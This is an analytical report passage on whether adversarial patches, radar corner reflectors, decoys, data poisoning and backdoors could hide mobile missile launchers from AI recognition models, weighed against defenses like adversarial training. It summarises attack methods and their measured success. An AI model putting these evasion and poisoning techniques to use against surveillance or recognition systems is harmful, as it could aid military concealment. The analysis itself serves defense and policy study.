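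Distance is the hardest condition to design around. Each pixel records the average brightness of a small area, so detail finer than a pixel disappears. If a truck has black and white stripes 5 centimeters wide and each pixel covers 30 centimeters, every pixel averages three black stripes and three white ones to plain gray. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, therefore remove such detail while designing the pattern. They also limit the pattern to colors their printer can reproduce and to the size of a flat panel on the vehicle.

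Distance also leaves the attacker fewer pixels to work with. In xView, a public collection of satellite images, each pixel covers a square of ground 30 centimeters on a side. A car 4.5 meters long and 1.8 meters wide therefore fills 15 × 6 = 90 pixels. A launcher 15 meters long and 3 meters wide would fill 500, about half as many as a CIFAR-10 image contains. A patch on the launcher would cover only some of those 500 pixels.

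The hiding side cannot choose the viewing angle either. A pattern on a flat roof looks half as long to a camera viewing it along its length from 60 degrees off the vertical. Sunlight, dust and leaves change the colors or cover part of the pattern, and a moving truck looks slightly different in every frame of video. Zhang and colleagues at RAND calculate that even if a patch worked in 99 percent of frames, video at 30 frames a second would yield a correct detection every 3.3 seconds. That assumes errors in successive frames are independent, which favors the searching side because successive frames look much alike.

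### The Jeep test

To see how much of an attack survives these losses, the RAND team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a desert property in Kern County, California, while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They recorded 22 video sequences, some with printed patches on the Jeep or on the ground along its route. The team attacked three versions of Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector. They had trained one further on satellite images, one on aerial photographs and one on drone footage of a Humvee. They designed the patches with full knowledge of these models.

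When the team added the patches to images digitally, detection rates fell to nearly zero for all three models. Printed patches were much less effective. From around 100 feet up, they could cause a model to mark the Jeep as two objects instead of one. From higher up, the camera could no longer distinguish the patterns, and the effect disappeared.

In their technical account of the same test, Hartnett and colleagues call the physical attacks "entirely ineffective". That sounds harsher than the RAND report's description, but the two descriptions are compatible if the aim is to hide the vehicle, because an analyst looking for a launcher would still find one that the model had marked as two objects.

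The test was small, some of the evaluation was qualitative, and the team did not vary the conditions systematically. None of the models was state of the art even at the time, and none had "Jeep" as a category. The xView model often labeled the Jeep a building even without a patch. A better detector might be harder to confuse, though a better attack might still work from higher up. Still, the printed patches failed even though the attacker had complete knowledge of the target model, which the hiding side would not have.

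Zhang and colleagues infer that at realistic surveillance distances, such as 250 kilometers, a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field. Patches that large could not be used on mobile vehicles and would be useful only for targets that rarely move.

The football field is a rough inference and may be too large, because the patch size needed depends on the area each pixel covers, and long-range cameras have telescopic lenses, which reduce that area. A drone with a typical wide-angle lens, filming in high definition from 100 feet, records about 2 centimeters of ground per pixel. A satellite with 30-centimeter pixels is about 15 times coarser, so a patch that had to be 1 meter across for the drone would have to be about 15 meters across for the satellite. That is much smaller than a football field but still several times wider than a truck, so RAND's conclusion about mobile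 vehicles holds.

### Other tests of printed patterns

At least one team has found printed patches useful against detection from the air. For *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), researchers placed printed patches on and near real cars, photographed them from above and ran a car detector on the pictures. They also examined the effects of lighting, weather and season, and concluded that such attacks are a "realistic threat". Patch size may explain part of the difference from RAND's result, since the ground around a parked car has room for a larger pattern than its roof does. A launcher that relies on a pattern on the ground loses that protection when it drives away.

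More recent work is closer to RAND's view. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) compares digital patches with printed ones photographed from the air, and Shrestha and colleagues describe the gap it found as large. In the same study, simulating different kinds of weather while designing the patches did not necessarily make the attack more effective.

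Shrestha and colleagues' own study has the most careful test of success. Any decal on a vehicle's roof hides part of it, so they compared each adversarial decal with a control decal of the same size. Most of the apparent success against object detectors came from having any decal there. In simulation, the adversarial pattern added at most 2.6 percentage points against any of the four detectors. It did better against some models that label an image pixel by pixel.

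The researchers expected the printer's limited color range to weaken the attack, and measured that range by printing and scanning a chart of 216 color samples. Restricting the design to those colors weakened the attack against some models but strengthened it against others. The limited color range is therefore probably not the main reason that printed patterns fail.

The researchers then printed decals and tested them physically. They detected no transfer from the simulation to the real world, but the test was too small to rule it out. The simulation had predicted a success rate of only 12.1 percent, which is below the test's upper bound of 13.3 percent.

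Some claims about military consequences are not based on physical tests. Chen, of the Chinese Aeronautical Establishment, reports in *The Risk and Opportunity of Adversarial Example in Military Field* (2022) that adversarial examples would have a "subversive impact" on military operations. Chen ran a commercial wargame in which one side's aircraft attacked an airfield. Without adversarial examples, the attackers destroyed the target in about 6 minutes and lost no aircraft. With them, the reconnaissance drone had to fly to within about 3 nautical miles to identify the target, air defenses shot it down, and the mission failed after 31 minutes with four aircraft lost.

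Chen represented the adversarial examples by lowering the target's detectability from 1 to a random value between 0.1 and 0.9. The game therefore assumes that an attack works and shows what might follow. It has some value as an illustration, because it shows that an attack can make the searching side lose time and aircraft even when the search eventually succeeds.

### How radar forms an image, and why paint doesn't matter

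The search also uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which a pattern that fooled every camera would not affect. A SAR aircraft or satellite sends radio pulses to one side as it moves and records the echoes. The delay of each echo gives the distance to whatever reflected it. An echo that arrives a microsecond later comes from 150 meters farther away, because the pulse travels there and back.

Delay alone cannot separate two objects at the same distance, so the radar also uses its own motion. As it passes, its distance to each point on the ground changes in a slightly different way, so each point leaves a distinctive pattern in the successive echoes. A computer combines the echoes from the whole stretch of flight as if a single antenna of that length, called the "synthetic aperture", had received them.

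Along the direction of flight, the radar can separate points as close together as roughly its wavelength divided by twice the angle, in radians, through which it views the target. With a wavelength of 3 centimeters, separating points 30 centimeters apart requires an angle of 0.03 ÷ (2 × 0.3) = 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees. An aircraft 5 kilometers away covers that angle by flying 250 meters.

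A radar image looks like a grainy black-and-white photograph, but its brightness shows how much radio energy came back. Smooth surfaces tilted away from the radar look dark, while metal edges and right angles look bright, so vehicles tend to stand out. Their appearance changes greatly with the viewing angle. Color makes no difference, because ordinary paint is far thinner than the wavelength and the metal underneath still reflects the pulse. Radar-absorbing paint is an exception, but Zhang and colleagues consider it too expensive to be likely on ground vehicles.

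The hiding side can change a radar image only by changing the energy that returns to the radar. It can transmit false signals or use corner reflectors, which are three metal plates at right angles. A pulse that enters the corner bounces between the plates and goes back toward the radar, so a small, cheap reflector can look as bright as a much larger object.

### RAND's reflector simulation

Zhang and colleagues tested reflectors only in simulation. They trained a detector called RetinaNet to find and identify ten types of military vehicle in images that another researcher had made by pasting radar pictures of the vehicles into larger radar scenes. They then calculated a reflector's echo and added it to the images.

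They measured performance by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 percent that rewards a detector for both locating an object and labeling it correctly. A score of 57 does not mean that the detector found 57 percent of the vehicles. It is respectable for this task, since the same kind of detector scores 40 to 60 on a standard collection of ordinary photographs.

| Condition | Mean average precision |
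|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| Reflectors on the vehicles | 32% |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
| Reflectors on the vehicles, after retraining the detector | 56% |

Reflectors on the vehicles seriously degraded the detector's performance, but retraining it on images that contained reflectors reversed nearly all of the loss. Zhang and colleagues also note that a reflector draws attention to its location. A bright spot usually indicates a man-made object, so the searching side may send a camera for a closer look.

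The retraining result is less reassuring if the attack is a surprise, because the searching side must first notice that its detector is missing vehicles. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult, since missed vehicles raise no alarm. Their retrained detector was also tested on the same arrangement it had trained on, a reflector at the center of each vehicle. They did not test larger reflectors, which they expect could hide a scene completely but would be too cumbersome to move.

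### Newer attacks on radar recognition

Researchers have since developed much stronger attacks on radar models but still have not tried them on a working radar. Many of their experiments use MSTAR, a collection of radar images that two US defense agencies assembled in the 1990s. It covers ten kinds of military vehicle, and RAND's pasted vehicles also came from it.

In January 2026, Zhang, Qin and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai published *SRAW-Attack*, a method that distorts the image instead of adding a pattern to it. The method calculates how to stretch and shift the image so that the model makes a mistake. It separates the central area containing the vehicle from the background, and allows more distortion in the background, where people are less likely to notice it.

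The researchers tested the attack on eight models, including both convolutional networks and transformers, all of which classified at least 96 percent of unaltered test images correctly. The attack succeeded 78.6 percent of the time on average, compared with 74.1 percent for the best of eight other methods. Adversarial training of one model reduced the attack's success rate against it from 81.7 to 63.0 percent. Two other defenses, which add random noise or compress the image, changed the success rate by only a few percentage points.

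These are all white-box results. The researchers altered real radar images only as digital files, and they call physical realization "challenging". The side hiding a launcher cannot warp the terrain around it. The researchers suggest that deceptive jamming, in which a transmitter sends the radar false echoes, might eventually produce a similar effect.

The attack works partly because radar models rely so heavily on the background, and this reliance may come from a flaw in MSTAR. All the images of a given vehicle type show the same physical scene from different angles, so a model can learn to recognize a tank by the ground around it. A military model trained on vehicles in many places might not have this weakness. The shared scene also makes high accuracy on MSTAR poor evidence that a model could find the same vehicles elsewhere.

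Lemeire, Law and colleagues (November 2025), in *SAIPAS*, simulate an attack that is closer to something a hiding side could build, using corner reflectors on and around a vehicle. Earlier studies of this kind assumed that the attacker knew the radar's viewing direction, which a hiding side often would not. Lemeire and colleagues calculate how each reflector's echo changes with the viewing angle, add the echoes to MSTAR images, and search for an arrangement that fools the model from as many directions as possible.

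When the attacker had full knowledge of the target model but did not know the radar's direction, the attack caused the model to misclassify 69.1 percent of the images it had previously classified correctly. Random arrangements with the same coverage of viewing angles caused it to misclassify only 7.4 percent, so the effect came mostly from the calculated placement of the bright spots, not their presence alone. Adding reflectors raised the rate to 82.2 percent, and removing one lowered it to 40.7 percent. When the attacker knew the radar's exact direction, the rate reached 99.2 percent, but that test used the same image on which the team had designed the attack.

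The attacks transferred unevenly between the five models. An arrangement designed on AConvNet fooled AlexNet 76.9 percent of the time, more often than it fooled AConvNet itself. Attacks designed on the other models were less effective against models they weren't designed on, and MobileNetV2 was the most resistant target throughout.

Lemeire and colleagues did not test their reflectors on a real radar, and they report that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack on SAR recognition. Their simulation leaves out shadows and the echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the reflectors. They also assume that the crew can position each reflector precisely and that the attacker knows the radar's technical specifications. If the vehicle moves relative to its background, the crew may have to readjust the reflectors. This is a drawback for launchers that rely on movement to survive, although SAR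 is mainly useful for finding them while they are parked.

Both studies count any wrong label as a successful attack, but the models can choose only among MSTAR's ten vehicle types, most of them military. A "fooled" model may have labeled a tank as an armored personnel carrier. Mislabeling a launcher in this way might remove it from a list of nuclear targets, or it might still lead an analyst to look more closely. The hiding side would most like a model searching a large scene to miss the vehicle altogether, but neither study tests for this.

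In the third study, *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (October 2026), Xing, Dai and colleagues attack cognitive radars, which use neural networks to interpret incoming signals and adapt to them. The networks in this study have a different task, which is to recognize the type of jamming the radar is receiving. The attacker adds a small pattern to the jamming signal so that the network misidentifies it.

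Xing and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, trained nine models of three general designs to recognize ten kinds of jamming. They designed attacks on each model and tried them on the other eight. Across the 72 combinations, the attacks succeeded 67.0 percent of the time on average, compared with 56.7 percent for the best earlier method. As with photographs, success varied with the models' designs. Attacks designed on convolutional networks succeeded 76.9 percent of the time against recurrent networks, which process a signal step by step, but only 52.7 percent of the time against transformers.

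This is the most thorough of the three studies on transfer, but it tests no images or launchers. All its signals are simulated, because real ones are secret. The team imitated timing errors, phase shifts and radio noise in software and left tests on radio hardware for later. Computing the attack took about 0.8 seconds per signal, while a jammer may have to respond within microseconds. The results would help the hiding side only if it were already jamming the radar, and the searching side could then try to locate the jammer by its transmissions.

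### How well RAND's conclusion has held up

RAND concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the Pentagon's systems than academic research implies. Later work mostly supports this for printed patches on moving vehicles. The main evidence against it is the 2021 test on parked cars. Of the two 2026 studies, one found a large gap between digital and printed patches, and the other found no detectable physical effect. Better methods of transferring attacks between models don't solve the problem, because they help attackers who lack knowledge of the target model, and RAND's patches failed even with that knowledge.

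RAND's conclusion about radar is less secure because its main test put a reflector at the center of each vehicle, and its attempt to optimize the placement covered only a few images. Lemeire and colleagues have since shown, at least in simulation, that careful placement makes a very large difference and that the attacker doesn't need to know where the radar will be. They have not shown that it works in the field, and the Jeep test showed that an attack can be much less effective there than in simulation. RAND's field evidence is all optical, so it doesn't show whether radar attacks would lose as much effectiveness.

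RAND was also judging the risk to military systems in general. An attack that hid one vehicle in ten would hardly affect most campaigns, but a disarming strike can fail if a single launcher survives. So even the 12 percent success rate in Shrestha and colleagues' simulation could matter, if the same launcher stayed hidden through repeated observation by different sensors.

RAND also argues that even where adversarial attacks work, simpler methods are often cheaper and more effective. When Zhang and colleagues tested a system that identifies speakers by voice, a calculated adversarial pattern lowered its accuracy from 82 to 70 percent, while degrading the recording lowered it to 32 percent. Similarly, a transmitter good enough to place false information in a SAR image could deceive human analysts as well as the model, so the hiding side would have little reason to use a signal that fooled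 only the model. A patch or a set of reflectors is likewise worth using only if it does better than a tunnel, a camouflage net or an ordinary decoy.

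## Decoys, changed appearance and corrupted training data

A country hiding its missile launchers can fool a recognition model without calculating an adversarial pattern. It can change how the launchers look, put out decoys, or tamper with the model's training images. Only the tampering is new, since armies used disguises and decoys against human observers long before AI.

The toy classifier from the discussion of adversarial examples shows the differences. Its score was 2a − b + 3c − 1.5, and the image with a = 0.5, b = 0.6 and c = 0.4 scored 0.1, which made it a "launcher". A crew that knows nothing about the weights could throw a dark tarpaulin over the part of the vehicle that c records, instead of calculating a small change to each pixel. If c falls to 0.1, the score drops to −0.8 and the label changes to "truck". This result depends partly on luck, because a bright tarpaulin would have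 raised the score. But a large change can also make the vehicle unlike anything in the training images, and a model's answers become unreliable on such images.

The tarpaulin is technically an adversarial example too, but the crew needs neither a surrogate model nor an attack that transfers, and the tarpaulin may also fool a person.

Unlike an adversarial example, which depends on an error by the model, a good decoy works because the image doesn't contain the information needed to tell it from a real launcher, so a better model doesn't necessarily help. If a plywood copy of the launcher also produces the values 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, the classifier labels it "launcher", and no other classifier could do better with those three pixels. Decoys can also protect a launcher that the model has found, because the searching side still has to work out which detections are real.

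Tampering with the training data changes the model rather than the launcher. If bad data lowered the weight on c from 3 to 2, the unaltered launcher would score −0.3 and the model would label it a "truck". The attacker would have to tamper with the data before the searching side trained the model, perhaps years before a crisis.

### RAND's evidence for cruder methods

RAND's main evidence for simpler methods is its speaker-identification test, in which Zhang and colleagues compared one adversarial attack with three crude ways of spoiling a recording.

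| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Adversarial pattern | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Lowering the sampling rate by 10 percent seriously reduced the model's performance, although a human listener couldn't hear the difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest training the model on recordings at many sampling rates, which would probably fix much of the problem.

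The comparison is less fair than it looks because the team took the adversarial pattern from an attack on a speech-to-text system and then tried it on the speaker-identification system. An attack designed for speaker identification might have done much better. Zhang and colleagues mention one, called FAKEBOB, that succeeded 70 to 100 percent of the time when played over the air, though they note that researchers usually run such tests in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone.

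The crude methods were also easier to notice. When the team plotted the recordings by their statistical properties, the quiet, static-filled and low-rate ones formed separate groups, while the adversarial ones were much harder to pick out. A hiding side that wants to conceal its interference from the searching side might therefore accept a weaker adversarial attack.

RAND tested only ways of hiding a target and left decoys for future work, so its finding gives little direct support for using them. The report does mention a drawback of decoys, which is that the searching side can train its model on every one it recognizes. Hiding a launcher avoids this drawback as long as the model misses it.

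### The Scud hunt of 1991

The best-known evidence on decoys and mobile launchers comes from the 1991 Gulf War, in which people rather than AI identified the targets. At the start of the war, in January, Iraq began firing Scud missiles from mobile launchers at Israel, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain. The missiles were inaccurate and carried conventional warheads, but the American-led coalition feared that its Arab members would leave if Israel retaliated. It sent aircraft to patrol the launch areas, and later American and British special forces to search on the ground. Loss puts the effort at roughly 1,500 air strikes in 43 days.

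Aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed about 20 more. Those totals should have raised doubts at the time, because American planners had estimated before the war that Iraq had only 36 launchers. A Pentagon study later judged this estimate too low, but probably not by enough to explain about 100 kills.

The Gulf War Air Power Survey, the official American study of the air campaign, could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed a single mobile launcher. In the passage that Loss quotes, the survey accepts that most of the crews did hit something, but "most, if not all" of the objects appeared to have been decoys, other things with Scud-like signatures, or vehicles such as tanker trucks, which looked the same as launchers to infrared sensors and radar. United Nations inspectors in Iraq after the war found no hard evidence of a destroyed launcher either,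 according to Air Force Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*. Iraq, which had an obvious interest in saying so, said that the coalition had missed every one, and Time reported that the UN had no evidence to disprove it. The survey did allow that aircraft might have destroyed a few.

Iraqi crews had learned to set up and fire in under half an hour, while Soviet crews took as long as 90 minutes. They could be five miles away within ten minutes of firing, which left an arriving aircraft with as much as 78 square miles to search. Patrolling aircrews sighted what they took to be launchers 42 times, but they could locate the target well enough to release a weapon only eight times.

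It is hard to say how much of this was due to decoys. A declassified American intelligence assessment from 1991, *Mobile Short-Range Ballistic Missile Targeting in Operation DESERT STORM*, attributes the many false targets both to decoys and to Iraq's habit of operating launchers in areas with plenty of other vehicles. The UN inspectors mentioned fuel trucks in particular, which were not built as decoys. The Scud hunt therefore shows that trained people can do badly at recognizing launchers from the air, but it doesn't show that decoys alone would have protected the launchers.

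The hunt may have been useful even without destroying launchers. Iraq fired 33 missiles in the first week and 55 in the remaining 36 days, a drop from 4.7 a day to 1.5. The declassified assessment says that the coalition's efforts may have contributed to the slower rate of fire, but that the figures are not conclusive. Launches also rose again in the final week. If pressure from the air did slow the crews, the hunt helped somewhat to limit damage, but as a disarming strike it would have failed completely.

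### How well 1991 predicts a modern hunt

Long and Green's *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* gives several good reasons to consider the Scud hunt a misleading analogy, though analysts often cite it as proof that mobile missiles are safe.

They argue that the United States had done almost no long-term study of the Scud force, whereas it had spent years learning how Soviet mobile missiles moved. The declassified assessment is somewhat more favorable about the preparations. According to it, analysts used the missiles' range to work out the likely launch areas before the war, and the launches confirmed their predictions. But the coalition didn't know where the hiding places and launch sites were inside those areas, which were still too large for aircraft to search effectively. Years of watching an opponent's exercises could supply some of that knowledge.

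Iraqi crews also received their orders by landline or courier, so there was little radio traffic to intercept. Long and Green doubt that a nuclear-armed state would do the same, because contact with its own weapons would be slow and fragile. It could let launcher crews fire on their own authority, but few leaders would want to. North Korea might still accept slow communications for a few days if the alternative was losing the launchers.

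The remaining differences concern the weapons and the stakes. The coalition used conventional bombs, which have to land close to the target, while a nuclear warhead can destroy a launcher even if its location is known only roughly. A Scud with its launcher weighs less than half as much as the Soviet SS-25, a mobile intercontinental missile, so it is easier to hide. This comparison applies to the largest Chinese and Russian missiles but is weaker for North Korea, most of whose launchers carry smaller missiles. Because Scuds carried only conventional warheads, pilots took few risks to find them, and would presumably take more to find a missile that could destroy an American city.

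Nuclear weapons also don't solve the problem of decoys. A large explosion makes up for not knowing exactly where a launcher is, but a warhead that destroys a plywood copy is still wasted. If the attacker has to barrage an area around each suspected launcher, it could waste several warheads on every convincing decoy.

Better sensors would help more. Long and Green describe stealthy drones that can watch a launcher for hours, systems that quickly combine radio intercepts to locate a transmitter, and small ground sensors that detect sound, vibration, heat and magnetism. An inflatable launcher might look real in a satellite image, but it doesn't shake the ground like a vehicle weighing tens of tons. Real mobile missiles also travel in convoys. The Soviet ones included a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a truck with a field kitchen and at least one security vehicle. A lone decoy would look suspicious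 to anyone who knew this, and copying the whole convoy would cost much more.

The United States prepared much more thoroughly for a second Scud hunt. Loss recounts that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, 15 intelligence agencies and military commands mapped possible launch areas, hiding places and the roads that launchers might use. No Scuds appeared during the invasion, so nobody found out whether the preparations would have worked.

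### Tires, painted bombers and the war in Iran

Recent wars include many examples of deception, but few have been shown to target a machine-learning model or to succeed.

The most famous example is Russia's use of car tires on its bombers. In August 2023, satellite photographs showed tires covering the wings and fuselage of Tu-95s at Engels, an air base that Ukraine had repeatedly attacked with drones. Some observers thought the tires were crude armor. The defense news site TWZ thought it more likely that Russia wanted to confuse missiles that find their target by comparing an infrared picture with stored images. Ukraine had recently begun using such missiles. TWZ's *Russia really is using tires to protect its bombers from attack* described the tactic's effectiveness as unknown.

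A year later, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, used the tires as an example in a talk about AI. With tires on the wings, Moore said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". TWZ's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats this as confirmation of Russia's purpose, which goes somewhat further than the remark. Moore described a weakness of models and gave no evidence of what Russia intended or whether any missile missed. A missile can also match images without a neural network. The tires are well documented and their purpose is a plausible inference, but their effect on any weapon is unknown.

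Moore's remark is still useful because it comes from someone who worked with military models. A model that has learned what a bomber's shape and color look like from above can fail when someone covers the wings with objects such as tires, and trying this doesn't require knowing the model's weights. But the bombers were parked at a known base, so the tires could at most have protected them from the last step of an attack, while a launcher's crew wants to stop the search much earlier.

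Russia has also painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac at Engels and the outline of a submarine at a naval base, and TWZ again infers that these are meant for imaging sensors. A flat silhouette might fool a model that looks only for outlines, but it has no height, casts no shadow and would do little against radar. TWZ adds that Ukraine has used physical decoys even more than Russia. When a decoy draws a missile, that doesn't prove AI chose the target, because a drone operator or an analyst looking at a photograph could have made the same mistake.

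The evidence from Iran is thinner and comes partly from the combatants. *Empty crates, decoys and desperation* (2026), published by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, claims that footage of American strikes shows attacks on decoys, empty crates and abandoned boats. An Israeli article, Wolman's *Not Only Missiles and Planes* (2026), also describes dummy targets in the war, along with AI-altered satellite images meant to mislead governments and the public. Such images are a bigger problem for journalists and outside analysts than for a military that operates its own satellites.

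Israel hunted Iranian launchers in June 2025, and again alongside the United States in 2026. Claims about how many they destroyed deserve caution, because a burning decoy can look much like a burning launcher from the air. Similar claims from the 1991 Scud hunt were discredited only after the war, when investigators reviewed the evidence and inspectors reached Iraq.

The searching side uses decoys as well. In September 2026, Newdick and Rogoway reported wreckage that they consider the clearest evidence yet of American air-launched decoys over Iran (*ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying*). These decoys imitate aircraft on radar and can lead air defenses to reveal themselves, which would make it safer to send in the drones that look for launchers.

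A missile can also release decoys in flight to protect its warhead from interceptors. Above the atmosphere, there is no air to slow light objects, so a balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and the defender has to tell them apart by small differences in temperature, motion or radar reflection. The air slows the balloon when both fall back to Earth, but by then there is little time left to intercept the warhead. A model trained to distinguish them may also lack training data, because the defender may never have seen the enemy's decoys. Decoys affect counterforce when an attacker counts on missile defenses to stop the few missiles that survive its strike.

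### Poisoned data and backdoors

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that a model learns something false. Loss lists it among the options for a state that wants to defeat an AI search for its launchers. The simplest version is to relabel some training images of launchers as trucks.

The scarcity of launcher images makes this attack more powerful. If only 100 of 10,000 training images show launchers, an attacker who relabels 20 of them corrupts 0.2 percent of the data but a fifth of the launcher images. The scarcity also helps the defender, since an analyst could check 100 images by hand in an afternoon.

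A backdoor is a more selective kind of poisoning. The attacker adds a mark, called a trigger, to a few training images and gives them all a label of its choice, such as "truck". The trained model still recognizes launchers without the trigger, so it passes its tests, but it classifies anything with the trigger as a truck. An adversarial patch has to exploit weaknesses the model already has, which often requires fine detail that a distant camera can't resolve. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the weakness, so the trigger can be a large, plain shape that remains visible in a coarse image.

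Researchers have extended these attacks from ordinary photographs to overhead images. *The emerging AI battlespace* (Jingjie He, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Brewer, Lin and Runfola of how susceptible networks trained on satellite images are to backdoors, and how to defend them. It also cites a 2023 study by Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi that built backdoors for remote-sensing data with a wavelet transform, a mathematical tool that separates an image's broad shapes from its fine detail. In experiments like these, researchers poison data they already control, but the difficult part for a hostile state is getting access to someone else's data.

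As with editing image files, an attacker already inside the searching side's network might do better by other means, such as deleting the model's detections. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) also describes ordinary cyberattacks as often more practical than adversarial ones for an attacker with such access. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) calls strong cyber defense the first line of defense against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks.

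An attacker may be able to poison a military model without entering the classified network. The model might start from a public backbone, train on images from a commercial supplier, or use labels from a contractor, and these sources may be less well guarded. But the attacker would have to guess which supplier mattered, and later training on clean images might weaken or remove the backdoor.

The hiding side might influence the training data without hacking, because it decides what its launchers look like when satellites pass overhead. It could fit a conspicuous canopy to every launcher it shows at parades and exercises, then remove the canopies in a crisis. Analysts would label every picture correctly, but the model might learn to recognize launchers by their canopies. The backgrounds in the MSTAR radar images can accidentally mislead models in a similar way. The canopy trick is hypothetical,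 and it would fail if the searching side had enough pictures of launchers without canopies.

### Whether AI helps deception more than detection

Geist has argued that AI may help deception more than detection, which would make launchers harder to find. Most of the worry about AI and nuclear weapons assumes instead that AI mainly helps the side doing the searching. Geist also argues, in *Deterrence under uncertainty*, that AI could have a huge effect on deterrence even if retaliatory forces remain safe.

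There is a reasonable case for this view. The hiding side knows where its launchers are and can photograph its own decoys from above, run several commercial models on the pictures, and improve any decoys that the models don't classify as launchers. AI could also help with deception work that used to take a large staff, such as scheduling the movements of 50 false convoys or generating believable radio traffic for them. Convincing movements and radio traffic matter more as sensors improve. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said that an inflatable F-35 would no longer fool anyone and that decoys now have to imitate a "pattern of life", according to TWZ. The searching side, meanwhile, has to see through nearly all of the deceptions to carry out a disarming strike.

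The main counterargument is that a richer searching side can learn countermeasures faster than a poorer hiding side can invent new tricks. Zhang and colleagues compare this contest to radar and jamming in the Second World War, where the advantage went to whoever noticed a new trick and responded first. They expect that devising a fix for an AI model would take days to weeks and that installing it could take only hours. They think retraining a model against a known attack is often trivial. The United States could afford to build copies of North Korea's decoys and photograph them in every season, while North Korea would have to pay for each new design from a far smaller budget.

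Moore's example of the tires suggests that money alone doesn't guarantee speed. Moore warned that if it takes six months to relabel the images and retrain the model, the adversary can put something else on the wings the next day. Zhang and colleagues also say that the time needed to notice an attack varies widely and depends partly on luck. For six weeks in 1991, aircrews reported decoys and tanker trucks as launchers. The coalition was counting these mistakes as successes, so it could hardly correct them.

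The reply is therefore most convincing for a long conventional war, in which the searching side can examine what it has hit and try again. It is much less convincing for a disarming strike. The hiding side could keep its best decoys and disguises in storage until a crisis, so the searching side would have no pictures of them to train on. The hiding side could not then practice with them in the open, and some would probably fail. But a missile attack takes less than an hour, and the searching side would need several days to fix its model, even by RAND's optimistic estimate.

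## Defenses: more sensors, tracking over time and human review

The searching side can start protecting its model long before a crisis. It can train the model to resist attacks, compare several sensors, track vehicles over time and have people check the results. Each of these defenses has a drawback, usually lower accuracy or added time.

### Hardening the model

Adversarial training trains a model on images altered to fool it. For each image x, the computer searches within distance ε of x for the altered image x′ that most raises the loss L(f(x′), y), then adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss on x′. It repeats both steps across the training set. In the toy classifier, changes of 0.05 per pixel were enough to relabel a launcher. Adversarial training would raise the launcher's score or shrink the weights until the same changes no longer flipped the label.

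A hardened model is usually worse at classifying unaltered images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured this loss of accuracy for 186 hardened models from a public leaderboard. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Image collection and largest change per pixel | Best ordinary model, no attack | Most robust model, no attack | Most robust model, under attack |
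|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 steps out of 255 | 99.5 | 93.6 | 75.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 steps out of 255 | 96.1 | 75.1 | 44.8 |
| ImageNet, 4 steps out of 255 | 91.0 | 78.8 | 62.1 |

The last column is close to a worst case for changes of this size, because the attacks had access to the model. The hiding side would have to develop its attack on a surrogate model and transfer it. In Fenaux and colleagues' tests, transferred attacks lowered the accuracy of hardened ImageNet models by about 4 points at most. Adversarial training therefore works fairly well against faint changes to every pixel.

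Part of the gap in normal accuracy comes from comparing different designs. Bunzel compared hardened ImageNet models with ordinary models of the same architecture and found that hardening lowered normal accuracy by 8.5 points on average. The searching side has to accept that loss even when no one is attacking. The newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024, so more recent training methods may do better.

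These figures are a poor guide to printed patches or tarpaulins, which change part of the image completely. Adversarial training also needs many labeled images, and the side searching for launchers has few that show them. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) tried it on a car detector with only 780 training images, taken by a fixed camera above a side street. The training was unstable and the results were bad.

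In their own, simpler method, they blacked out everything in the training images except the cars and put patches of random noise on the cars, so that the model learned to recognize a car without its surroundings and despite a patch on its roof. A model trained only on these images raised many false alarms, so they finished by mixing in complete images.

They then tested printed patches on the roofs of real cars. The patches cut the undefended detector's average confidence that a car was present from 0.83 to 0.01. A detector with ordinary extra training on images of the street scored 0.38, below the usual threshold of 0.50, while the new method scored 0.75. Without patches, the new method scored slightly lower than ordinary training in sharp images (0.92 compared with 0.96) and much lower in blurred ones (0.65 compared with 0.95). In digital tests, the best attack designed with full knowledge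 of the defense lowered its confidence to 0.48.

The 0.01 result is also a clear success for printed patches seen from above, unlike the result of RAND's Jeep test. But the attacker had the same training images as the defender, from the same fixed camera, which made the attack much easier than it would be for the hiding side.

Another defense against a patch is to find it and remove it before the detector processes the image. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun et al., 2025) compared 11 patch defenses, most of which work roughly this way, on photographs of people. Under attack, the detectors' average precision was 31 percent with no defense and 77 percent with the best one.

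One defense that did nearly as well as the best one took about 30 seconds per image. Covering North Korea's roughly 120,000 square kilometers at 30-centimeter resolution would take about 7.7 million images of the size tested, 416 pixels on a side. With 10,000 processors, one pass over the country would take more than six hours. The best defense was also among the fastest, so the searching side could avoid this delay.

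Attacks designed around a particular defense often got past it. Retraining the defenses on a wide variety of patches helped by about 15 points on average, but unevenly. Against one type of patch left out of the retraining, average precision rose from 4 to 71 percent with one defense but only from 18 to 22 percent with another. The searching side could not know in advance how much retraining would help against a pattern it had never seen.

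### Spare models, scrambled images and retraining

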